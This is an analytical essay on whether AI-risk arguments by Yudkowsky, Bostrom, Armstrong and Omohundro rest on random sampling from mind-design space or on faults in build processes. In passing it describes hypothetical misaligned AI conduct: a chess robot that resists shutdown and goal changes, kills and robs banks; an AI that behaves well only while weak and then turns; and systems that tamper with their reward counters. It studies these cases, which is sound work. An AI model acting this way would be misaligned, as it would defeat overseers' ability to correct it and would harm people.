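Yudkowsky wrote about small targets for more than a decade without separating the two readings, so attributing either one to him requires checking what he claims in each text. He is committed to the random-sampling reading if he asserts a distribution over minds and concludes that an AI will probably be unfriendly because most possible minds are. If he describes a fault in a build process, he is using the optimization-process reading. In many passages he claims only that good goals are difficult to specify, which is compatible with both.

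### The papers of 2001 and 2004

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky treats an AI's psychology as heavily dependent on its designers' decisions. He considers a sceptic who imagines asking an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replies that the story upsets an audience only because everyone in it, including the sceptic, already knows that this would be unfriendly. People make that judgement with complicated mental machinery, and if designers could build an AI that fully understood the machinery, they might not have to compromise. This is a fairly hopeful claim about how difficult it would be to build a Friendly AI. At the time, he thought such stories were mostly anthropomorphic, meaning that people were projecting human traits onto machines.

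By 2004 Yudkowsky was telling such stories himself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the AI trained to make humans smile and another whose goal is defined by a reward button, which users press when the AI pleases them. The second AI may fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. In both cases the builders' criterion is at fault.

Yudkowsky also lists ways to wipe out the human species, which he calls an easier problem than Friendly AI. Builders could probe around among AI designs for things that work and tack them together without knowing why they work. They could use a method such as directed evolution, which does not hold the AI's goal fixed while the AI changes. They could have a theory good enough to hold the goal fixed but not good enough to tell them what their chosen goal would really do. Or they could rely on brute force, since faster computers let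 people succeed with less understanding. (He thinks that extra computing power doesn't help with Friendly AI at all.)

Everything on this list is something builders do. Directed evolution comes closest to a random draw, because a goal that shifts a little at each of a million revisions could end up almost anywhere. But that randomness would come from this particular method, and Yudkowsky's remedy is a different method that keeps the goal stable.

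### The chapter on global risk

Yudkowsky (2008) gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The map of mind design space comes early in the chapter, as part of a long attack on anthropomorphism. He recalls the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a monstrous insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Yudkowsky also describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996), whose subjects believed that God can attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described him as doing one thing at a time. Another group, given the same stories about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp, also gave it human limits, though to a lesser degree.

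Yudkowsky argues from the size of mind design space that nobody can predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place, because two AI designs can differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. This removes one reason to expect an AI to be kind, namely that we would be kind in its position, and also one reason to expect it to resent its makers. The argument doesn't provide a probability for either outcome.

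Yudkowsky criticizes pessimists as strongly as optimists for overlooking an AI's motives. He describes someone who reasons that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning, which he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, omits the premise that the superintelligence would want to build them. His first serious example is the argument that we should not build AI because a sufficiently powerful one could wipe out humanity. This argument also needs the premise that the AI would decide to do so. He finds the same gap in the argument that we should build AI because it could develop life-saving medicine.

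#### The Toyota Corolla

Yudkowsky's argument looks most like random sampling in a passage about a car. He writes that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would give a useful working car, and that someone assembling molecules at random would need many ages of the universe to get one. He adds that nobody could make even a decent wagon by sawing boards randomly and nailing them together according to coin flips.

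Yudkowsky uses random assembly here to show how much work the designer did. A Corolla's designer had to hit a tiny target merely to produce something that runs, so the car is evidence of a powerful optimization process, even though some designs would be faster, safer and more efficient. He adds that this view assumes the designer was trying to make a vehicle, and he thinks that assumption should be explicit.

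If we replace the Corolla with a working AI, the same reasoning shows that somebody optimized hard for something, but not whether human welfare was part of what they wanted. A reader who applies the coin flips to an AI's goals will arrive at the random-sampling reading. Yudkowsky doesn't do this in the passage, where he is explaining why factories can't assemble cars at random.

In his other example from the same part of the chapter, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict where they will end up. He uses "target" to mean the region that an optimization process steers towards. On this account, one predicts where a powerful AI will end up by learning its target, and the number of other places it might have gone hardly matters.

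#### Choosing one process

In the section called "Aiming at the target", Yudkowsky tells readers to resist the temptation to "spread quantifiers" (words such as "all", "some" and "none") "over all possible minds". He says storytellers announce that AIs will attack with robot armies or that AIs will cure cancer, because a story that made the outcome depend on how people built the AI would lose its audience. But people need to understand that dependence to steer the future. If we don't steer, he writes, we risk "ending up where we are going". This suggests a process that already has a direction, unlike a lottery.

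He then says that the task is to choose into existence one particular powerful optimization process whose benefits people can legitimately assert, not to predict what AIs in general, or even an arbitrary AI design, will do. This is a claim about what builders have to achieve, and someone could accept it whatever proportion of possible minds were friendly.

Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky urges readers not to start inventing reasons why "a fully generic optimization process" would be friendly. This warning is harder to classify. "Generic" could mean a typical member of the whole space, in which case he would be suggesting that a typical process is unfriendly. But he supports the warning with the example of natural selection. Many biologists before the 1960s expected natural selection to do nice things and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. They were disappointed because they had started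 from a nice result and worked backwards, while natural selection was not selecting for that result. On balance, the passage fits the optimization-process reading better, since its evidence is one known process with its own criterion.

Yudkowsky also uses the size of the space to argue for hope. When people tell him that Friendly AI is impossible, he replies that they are making a claim about every possible mind, including human beings, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer. He admits that Friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but he thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable and that nobody will get around to solving it in time. He bases this gloomy forecast on how people behave and does not mention what fraction of minds is friendly.

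Yudkowsky loosely divides the ways an attempt at Friendly AI could fail into two categories. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who sincerely believes that communism will make everyone happy and builds an AI to implement it. The AI would be unable to reconsider communism as a means to happiness after learning more about it. A technical failure occurs when the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Both categories describe mistakes by builders, and he has no separate category for an unlucky draw.

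### "All", "some" and "most"

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), from the online collection Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives 2 to the power of a trillion as the number of chances for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim about at least one mind to be true. People can easily mistake this figure for an estimate of how likely unfriendly AI is.

Showing that "all minds are friendly" is false, or that "at least one mind is unfriendly" is true, doesn't establish what share of possible minds are friendly. Both results hold if a vast space of minds contains exactly one unfriendly mind. They also hold if it contains exactly one friendly mind, even though the friendly share has fallen from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

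A space that large also gives "at least one mind is friendly" as many chances to be true as "at least one mind is hostile". Yudkowsky warns against saying that no minds do something as well as against saying that all of them do. He concludes that people should ask how a mind's particular make-up causes it to act as it does, because some other mind in the space will act differently.

The word "chances" suggests that each mind is an independent trial, but no number of minds could refute a claim that is true by definition. Arbital's discussion of the orthogonality thesis acknowledges this weakness. Someone could argue just as well from the size of the space that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. A critic could reply that such minds would be weak, or unlikely to occur in the real world, and say the same of paperclip maximizers. So for anyone who does not already accept the orthogonality thesis, the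 size of the space supports at best what Arbital calls an "ultraweak" version of it.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* says explicitly that the argument does not rule out claims about most minds. The practical advice is that if an undesirable property seems to hold for most designs, builders may be able to find an unusual design that lacks it. Showing that the property does usually hold would still require some other argument.

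### Tanks and smiling faces

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a build process going wrong is a story about the US Army, which is said to have wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set until it sorted them correctly. It then sorted the other half correctly too. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns in the 2008 chapter that the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. It can still illustrate a type of mistake, but it isn't evidence of how often the mistake happens.

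He used the story against a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reward them. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling and frowning faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent AI with this goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its makers would see nothing wrong until it was too late to change it.

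Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by tiny molecular pictures.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered by counting the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" includes some of these images and excludes the rest, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Any realistic set of labelled photos is consistent with an unimaginable number of these concepts, which differ in whether they include molecular smiley faces.

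Yudkowsky says that the AI's choice of concept depends on its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some generalisations over others, and that this bias may not favour the concept the user has in mind. His argument looks like a counting argument, but he does not conclude that the AI will pick a concept at random.

The tank story would make no sense if learning were a random draw. Suppose that every concept consistent with the first hundred photos were equally likely. Half of these concepts would classify any new photo as showing a tank and half would not, so the network would have had about 1 chance in 10³⁰ of sorting the second hundred photos correctly. In the story it got all of them right because it had learned a simple rule, though the wrong one. A second network trained on the same photos might well have learned the same rule.

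Hibbard was surely right that a superhuman recogniser could tell a human face from a molecular cartoon of one. Yudkowsky answers that noticing the difference is easy, and that the hard part is drawing the line between "smile" and "not smile" where people would want it. Most people would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. They reject the molecular smiley face because they know what the AI is for, and that knowledge isn't in the photos. The smiley face is a rather weak example, since builders who have heard of it can add smiley faces to the training set as negative examples. Yudkowsky's broader worry is that people won't think of most borderline cases in advance.

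Yudkowsky's stronger example comes near the end of the essay, where he supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely and the AI's concept covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A superintelligent AI would then wire a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this, because the AI already recognizes smiles perfectly and the criterion itself is wrong. In 2004 Hibbard had changed his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the definition of happiness. Yudkowsky objected that the AI might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

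The exchange includes two of the ways a search can miss its target: using too few test cases and using the wrong criterion. Neither failure depends on how rare good goals are among all possible goals.

### The lottery ticket

The best evidence that Yudkowsky sometimes used the random-sampling reading is *Value is Fragile*, an essay he published in January 2009. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the institute he co-founded, quotes the essay's thesis that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Yudkowsky argues that human values have several parts and that losing just one can ruin everything. Without anything like boredom, for example, an AI might find the best experience it can and repeat it forever.

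The essay makes a claim about proportions as well as about the size of the target. It says that the "vast majority" of possible expected utility maximizers (agents that always choose the action with the best average result by their own scoring) would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found. Readers objected to this at once. In the discussion below the essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one commenter said that the central claim was not properly defined until someone specified how to list the possible goals and sample from them. Another said that "vast majority" needs a measure suited to evolution, in which a mutation that drives an equally probable competitor extinct should count for far more than that competitor.

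One reply in the discussion, almost certainly by Yudkowsky, compares his task to explaining why someone's "randomly chosen lottery ticket" won't win. It cites a big space, a small target and poor aim. This is as close as his texts from these years come to the random-sampling reading, because a lottery is a random draw in which the size of the space determines the odds.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky adds that if the targeting information disappears, so does the good outcome. The lottery therefore illustrates what happens when the build process contains no information about human values. This conditional claim is sound for the same reason that applied to the million species: a process with no connection to human values could hit them only by luck. It leaves open how much of the information a real project would lose. "Poor aim" is also an odd description of a random ticket, because a random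 draw involves no aiming.

The economist Robin Hanson then asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. The answer was that evolution's path looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. This is reasonable, since any values evolution produced would have looked lucky to the creatures that held them.

Later in the discussion someone, again apparently Yudkowsky, rated how likely different minds would be to have certain human traits.

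| Trait | Evolved alien species | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Human-style boredom, with a desire for steady novelty | Medium | Low |
| Sense of humour | Low | Low |

The ratings in the last column assume that the AI began as a self-improving "code soup" or that foolish humans programmed it until it took off by itself. The ratings differ between the two columns because the minds come about differently. Pleasure and pain are likely in aliens, for example, because natural selection can produce learning from reward more easily than reasoning about consequences. Someone estimating shares of the whole space of minds would have no reason to use two columns. As one commenter complained, most of the ratings came without supporting arguments, so they are better evidence of how Yudkowsky approached the question than of what the answer is.

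### Difficulty in the later summaries

In his later summaries, Yudkowsky wrote mostly about how difficult Friendly AI is. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he argued that the problem is solvable, but not simply or trivially. In 2013 he condensed his position into five theses, on the intelligence explosion, orthogonality, instrumental convergence, the complexity of value, and the fragility of value. None of them gives a probability that an AI will be unfriendly. He used the theses to derive the lemma that making an AI Friendly adds a large but limited amount of difficulty.

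Yudkowsky also wrote much of the AI material on Arbital, which distinguishes most sharply between possibility and difficulty. Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, and says nobody could encode it in one page of Python. It acknowledges that this can't be definitely established without first settling some questions about the nature of ethics. The copy titled *complexity of value* adds that the possibility of paperclip maximizers does not by itself make good AI difficult. If the right goal were only slightly more complex than "make diamonds", building a nice AI might not be especially hard, even though many other AIs would not be nice.

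Arbital uses the orthogonality thesis as a premise to argue that people can build a nice AI and that, if they fail, the AI will not correct their mistake. The core of this policy argument is a further claim, called implementation dependence, that the methods humans could actually use to build AI are varied enough to produce both AIs that share human values and AIs that don't. Anyone who thinks nearly all usable methods lead to one particular goal has to reject this claim.

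Yudkowsky did defend one very high probability on the site, 99%, for a claim about what could exist. Readers could vote on how probable the orthogonality thesis was, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano teased him about the votes of 99%, which seemed far too confident on some interpretations. Yudkowsky answered that he meant a paperclip maximizer could exist that was, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. When Christiano still found 99% too high, Yudkowsky replied that he had not said it lightly.

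Christiano himself worried that perhaps only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them. This would be a serious fault in the available methods, and it would make friendly AI much less likely than a simple count of possible designs suggests.

### What the institute published

Documents from Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), sometimes infer a small probability directly from the vastness of a space of possibilities. For example, in discussing a superintelligent machine's motives, MIRI's FAQ says that human minds are a tiny dot in the space of all possible mind designs, and that very different kinds of minds are "unlikely" to share the complex motivations of humans and other mammals. The footer suggests that Luke Muehlhauser wrote the FAQ, so these words should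 not count as Yudkowsky's.

However, the passage begins with an exception for whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer. An emulated brain would be a machine mind like any other on the map, but the FAQ exempts it because of how people would make it. So even here the improbability depends on assuming that the build process will not copy human motives. The FAQ never defends this assumption for other methods. A few questions later, it lists even brain emulation, along with evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and reinforcement learning, as a method whose eventual goal may be very hard to predict.

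Much of the FAQ's section on Friendly AI is about bad criteria. An AI told to minimize suffering might kill everyone, and one told to maximize pleasure might keep people in jars with their brains rewired. Listing everything a superintelligence should avoid would be like writing a cake recipe that says not to use avocados, not to use a toaster, and so on without end. These examples would be just as worrying if good goals were common.

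The clearest statement of the random-sampling reading is in *Complexity of value*, an entry on the LessWrong Wiki, a community site. According to the entry, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program for them is long, and therefore "a random AGI [artificial general intelligence] is highly unlikely" to maximize them. This inference from description length to probability works only if something like the 2⁻ᴷ weighting describes how AIs get their goals. The next sentence instead warns that a "poorly constructed" AGI might turn people into blobs of perpetual orgasm. That is a different argument, though the wiki's editors evidently did not notice the change. The entry describes the idea as a major theme of Yudkowsky's, but nothing shows that he wrote the entry.

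Yudkowsky co-wrote the institute's 2010 summary. He and his colleagues argue there that fixed values would be bad, since an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, but that most random changes to values would be even worse. This is a claim about proportions, and it seems right for the same reason that most random changes to a working program break it. They use it to explain why an AI's values should not be left to drift. They also say they don't see it as their job to predict whether things will go well or badly, because intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) end their paper with recommendations for improving the odds of a controlled intelligence explosion.

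The two vocabularies can appear in one sentence. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker hopes to learn the "distribution" of AIs worse than paperclip maximizers around Friendly AIs in mind design space, and how much extra optimization power builders would need to get past them. A design that narrowly misses being Friendly could be worse than one that misses by a lot. "Distribution" here describes where the bad designs lie, and the builders are trying to steer between them.

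Readers challenged the FAQ's approach when its author announced it on the forum LessWrong under the title *Singularity FAQ*. One commenter objected that the tank story, which the FAQ retells, describes a textbook error that practitioners routinely solve. The author answered that it was still unsolved as a fundamental problem. The commenter also disliked the FAQ's statement that an AI's eventual goal may be hard to predict, and wrote that "you don't predict goals, you make them a certain way". The author replied that in many AI designs people can't explicitly make the goals. If that is true, it is a much better reason for concern than the tiny dot, because builders of those designs would lack a way to choose the goals directly.

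## What Bostrom and Omohundro wrote

Neither Bostrom nor Omohundro wrote a paper that contains the whole small-target argument, though people cite both for it. Bostrom argues that almost any goal is possible and adds a few remarks about which goals are easy to build. Omohundro starts with a goal that designers chose and asks what a capable machine would do to achieve it.

### The human cluster

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster, and he uses this to warn against anthropomorphism. People say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate, or that their car didn't want to start, and he thinks they are liable to misjudge an AI's motives in the same way.

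Bostrom compares an AI with a space alien. Because the alien evolved, it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury or its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things, even slightly.

Bostrom expects more familiar motives from an alien than from an AI because aliens are products of evolution, which gives the species it shapes similar motives. Shares of mind space alone would give him no grounds for this expectation, since aliens and AIs both lie outside the human cluster. His phrase "some random intelligent alien" refers to a random member of the evolved species.

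### Possible goals and easy goals

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis so that people with very different views of ethics can accept it. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He allows that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. Even then, an agent could be superb at planning and prediction but lack whatever faculty people need to understand those facts.

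Bostrom makes a similar point with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the thesis requires only that the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which agents could "in principle" exist. He describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. The graph doesn't show where real agents would fall.

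In a footnote, Bostrom says he is making no claim about how easy it would be in practice to install "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". People usually overlook that this disclaimer covers arbitrary goals as well as human-respecting ones. Neither the thesis nor the footnote implies that a bad goal is more likely than a good one.

The asymmetry comes from two brief remarks elsewhere in the paper. Bostrom comments that simple goals are easier to build than human-like ones, and in the conclusion he says that a superintelligence which values only the digits of pi is "no less possible" than a benevolent one and "probably technically easier" to build. "No less possible" follows from orthogonality, but "probably technically easier" is a claim about the build process, and Bostrom gives almost no argument for it.

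Calculating the digits of pi is the best example for Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than human values. A program that does it fits on a few lines, while nobody has a program that calculates human welfare. Making paperclips is harder to specify, because the machine has to recognise paperclips and someone must decide whether a bent one counts. Even if Bostrom is right about every simple goal, forecasting what goal a machine will have also requires some idea of what builders will attempt, since those who aim for a harder goal won't necessarily end up with a simple one.

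### Three ways to predict an AI's behaviour

Bostrom denies that orthogonality makes a superintelligent AI unpredictable, and he offers three ways to predict what it would be motivated to do:

- **Design competence.** If the programmers can reliably give the AI the goal they choose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. We need to know who will build it and what they want.
- **Inheritance.** An AI that someone creates directly from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, may inherit that person's motives. Bostrom urges caution here, because the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
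- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Even if we know little about an AI's final goal, we can ask which means would serve a wide range of goals, and expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to use them.

Someone who accepted the random-sampling reading could work out what most possible goals are like and predict that the AI's goal will be typical, but the list doesn't include this fourth method. Design competence and inheritance, which are on the list, instead use facts about how the AI is built.

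Convergent reasons come closest to sampling, since Bostrom says they let us predict something even when we know "virtually nothing" about the final goal. His examples are reasons to preserve oneself, keep one's present goals, become more intelligent, and acquire better technology and more resources. They apply even to an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to check, and then to check again. If using the resources had no downside for the AI and it had no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

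Bostrom also limits the claim, so the prediction depends on the agent's situation as well as its goal. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything, and he says nobody yet fully understands how rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning.

An AI's situation can also hide its goal. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as this gets it more digits. Bostrom writes that if destroying humanity would ever get it more, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Years of good conduct would therefore be weak evidence of an acceptable goal, however common or rare such goals are.

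### The hurried programmer

In chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeats much of the 2012 paper and turns the remark about easy goals into an account of how someone might build the wrong AI. He adds that a meaningless, simple goal is easier for people to code and easier for an AI to learn. A programmer would therefore install this kind of goal if he wanted the quickest route to a working AI and didn't much care what the AI did beyond behaving impressively.

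This programmer is conducting a search. His criterion is quick, impressive performance, which leaves the final goal open, so he picks whichever goal is easiest to install. Ten hurried programmers with the same tools might well install much the same goal.

In chapter 8, Bostrom asks whether catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He now says the pi-calculating AI would be a lot easier to build, where earlier he said "probably" easier. He infers that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have some such "random or reductionistic final goal". This is the closest he comes to the random-sampling reading, and a reader who saw only this sentence could reasonably take "random" that way. But he bases the inference on how easy such goals are to build, not on how many there are. He also writes "may", which is weaker than the conclusion of the small-target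 argument.

The rest of the chapter is largely about projects that choose a goal carefully and still fail. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom worries about an AI that makes people smile in a way nobody wanted, and about one that behaves well only while it is weak. He attributes both failures to what the builders specified or could observe.

The account of the hurried programmer is less convincing as a forecast, because a company that plans to sell an AI system has to care what the system does, at least where customers can see it. The account also assumes that installing a goal is a separate step, in which the programmer can easily choose a goal like calculating digits of pi.

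### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that orthogonality needed a fuller defence. He begins *General Purpose Intelligence* by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. Bostrom had already made an exception for minds that want to be stupid, and Armstrong adds that an agent can't function if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

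He also limits the thesis to a claim about which agents could exist. He does not try to show that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely as it develops, so the selection-pressure objection does not apply to his version.

His main argument starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal reasoner, which would pursue whatever reward signal someone connected to it. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so it can't exist. But suppose an agent with AIXI's computing power had some goal G, and set out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G. If it succeeded, the machine would be a possible intelligent agent with goal G, even though its designer could not exist.

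Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal G has to say that this designer would fail. According to Armstrong, they must also say that a human society would fail even if it had a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. (He suggests a motive that would work for any goal. A powerful and truthful being offers the society great rewards for the design and destruction for failure, and promises never to run the machine.)

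A determined opponent could accept all this, because if no efficient machine with goal G is possible, nobody could design one, however long they tried. So the argument doesn't refute the opponent, but it shows that they have to believe a great deal when the goal is something like making paperclips. It can't show how often anyone would build such a machine, since one success in a million years would be enough to prove that it is possible.

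Armstrong says his results make the restricted thesis more likely for AI systems that people could actually build, but do not prove it. For these systems, he therefore argues for a still weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little. One of his arguments is that human motives vary widely, since people have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and self-cannibals. He thinks that if even one person ever had a certain goal, we could build an AI with the same goal, most obviously by copying that person's brain.

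Armstrong also says that human goals are the easiest for us to understand, and so the easiest to try to put into an AI. He expects that people could give most human goals to the first human-level AIs. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's remark that simple, inhuman goals are easier to build, but the two may have different methods in mind. A team that copies brains gets human goals with no extra work and would struggle to make an AI that cared only about pi, while a team that writes its AI's goal by hand would find the pi goal easier. Which goals are easy therefore depends on the method, and neither author could know in advance which method would succeed. Armstrong's view is also less comforting than it sounds, because his examples of human motives include the enjoyment of public torture.

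In a short section for AI designers, Armstrong says that a specific team will build the first AI systems, using specific methods and with specific goals in mind. The team may fail to give the AI those goals, or may succeed and then realise that they were the wrong ones. Whatever method the team uses will probably focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". Here the narrow target is whatever the builders aim at, which may or may not be acceptable. Armstrong concludes that, for designers, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. He is defending that thesis and assumes the optimization-process reading.

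### The chess robot

Omohundro's best-known example contains no mistake in giving the AI its goal. As Omohundro (2013) describes it in *Rational agents have universal drives*, the robot's designers want it to win as many games of chess as possible against good players, and that is exactly what it wants. (Its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, counts nothing else.) The trouble comes from the means:

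1. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games. It therefore has a reason to stop them, and if a roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently. Its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.
2. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. So it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
3. If someone changed its goal to include checkers, it would play less chess. It therefore has a reason to resist the change.

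In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the first step to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try to stay on. He says his nine-year-old nephew understands this and explains it to friends, while adults at his lectures have stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

The conditional is about one goal, playing chess. A critic could attack it by showing that the robot would be unable to resist, or that its designers would give it other goals as well. But it would still hold if 99% of all possible goals were safe, as long as chess was among the other 1%. Omohundro's argument supports the small-target argument by explaining why many goals that sound harmless are not acceptable, but it doesn't depend on the target being small.

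In the 2008 paper, Omohundro claims that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". In a talk based on the paper, he says he doesn't care what the goal is, or whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all such systems face the same pressure to become rational. Suppose you would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. You could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel, without ever being better off by your own standards. A system that can redesign itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and the end point is an agent with consistent preferences.

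Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, adds a pressure on the builders. He writes that military and economic competition drives the development of autonomous systems, and that designers will want theirs to act approximately rationally. Both pressures push systems in one direction, so neither resembles a random draw.

Bostrom doubts that the pressure is as strong as this. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or never bets, has little to gain from removing every inconsistency. This is a good objection to the claim that all advanced systems will become perfectly rational, but a much weaker one to the chess robot example, because the robot needs only to predict that it can't play while it is off.

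#### Exceptions and countermeasures

Omohundro admits that some agents would not protect their goals. For example, a system whose goal is to keep the value of its stored utility function at zero for as long as possible would do best by overwriting that function. He dismisses this case as "probably not the sort of system we want to design" because he is thinking about what builders will do. Someone counting possible goals would still have to include it, even if nobody wanted to build such a system.

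The talk also gives an example of a badly chosen criterion. Suppose the chess robot's goal is to increase the number in a register that counts its wins. The robot can then change the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro proposes stating the goal in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world.

According to the 2008 abstract, the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Despite the similar wording, this condition differs from the small-target argument's "unless someone aims for them", because the designers of the chess robot gave it the goal they intended and still have to add something to counteract the drives. Omohundro recommends "prosocial terms" in the utility function, together with laws and enforcement like those that usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm.

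The size of the target affects how much builders have to add. Counteracting the drives would be easy if one extra term made the robot safe, but Omohundro's talk suggests it is harder than that. If builders gave a system a revulsion at changing its own code to stop it from improving itself, it might build a second system to do the work. Omohundro says there are "a million ways to get around constraints". If he is right, acceptable goals are hard to specify, but he is describing a difficulty and not giving a probability.

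### Goals that someone chose to make harmful

One sentence in Omohundro (2013), *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, does look like a claim about proportions: "most simple utility functions will cause harmful behavior". He doesn't say how he would count simple utility functions. The claim is still plausible, because a simple function will usually omit people, and the chess robot is an example of what may follow from that.

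He does not go on to argue that an AI will probably be harmful because most simple functions are. Instead he lists seven kinds of harmful system, from bad to worse:

| Kind of system | What makes it harmful |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | The designers meant it to be safe and made mistakes |
| Simplistic | The designers meant no harm, but its goal has harmful side effects |
| Greedy | It wants to control as much matter and energy as possible |
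| Destructive | It wants to use up as much energy as possible, as fast as possible |
| Murderous | It wants to destroy other systems |
| Sadistic | It wants to thwart the goals of other systems |
| Sadoprolific | It wants to create as many other systems as possible and thwart them |

Builders could produce the sloppy and simplistic systems by accident. Most of the other five have goals that someone would have to choose. Omohundro expects this to be easy once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, since a simple change to its utility function could make a system sadistic.

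Sadoprolific goals are presumably a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a random draw would almost never produce one. Their rarity gives no protection against a malicious programmer, who could produce one on the first attempt. Better methods for giving AI systems their goals would make this danger worse, because such a programmer could use them to aim accurately at a terrible goal.

Omohundro therefore writes about prevention and policing. He compares harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out early and very hard to contain later. He also thinks harmful systems have an advantage in a fight because they don't have to obey the limits that make other systems safe, so a safe system would need more resources to keep up. This advice doesn't depend on what share of simple utility functions is harmful.

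### From "almost any goal" to a random goal

Bostrom and Omohundro both say that certain means are useful for almost any goal. That doesn't establish that an AI will probably have a reason to use those means, because the probability also depends on how its goal is chosen. For example, only 1,000 of the whole numbers from 1 to a million are perfect squares, so almost any number in that range has a square root that isn't a whole number. Yet a teacher who sets an exercise on square roots will choose numbers like 49 and 81.

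One can make a forecast either by looking at the goals that builders are likely to choose, as Omohundro does with chess, or by putting a probability distribution on the goals. Three formal treatments of instrumental convergence differ on this point.

#### A fixed goal

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models one agent with one utility function and uses no distribution. The universe is divided into separate regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the regions. The agent can collect resources in one region and use them in another, and it always follows a plan with the highest possible score.

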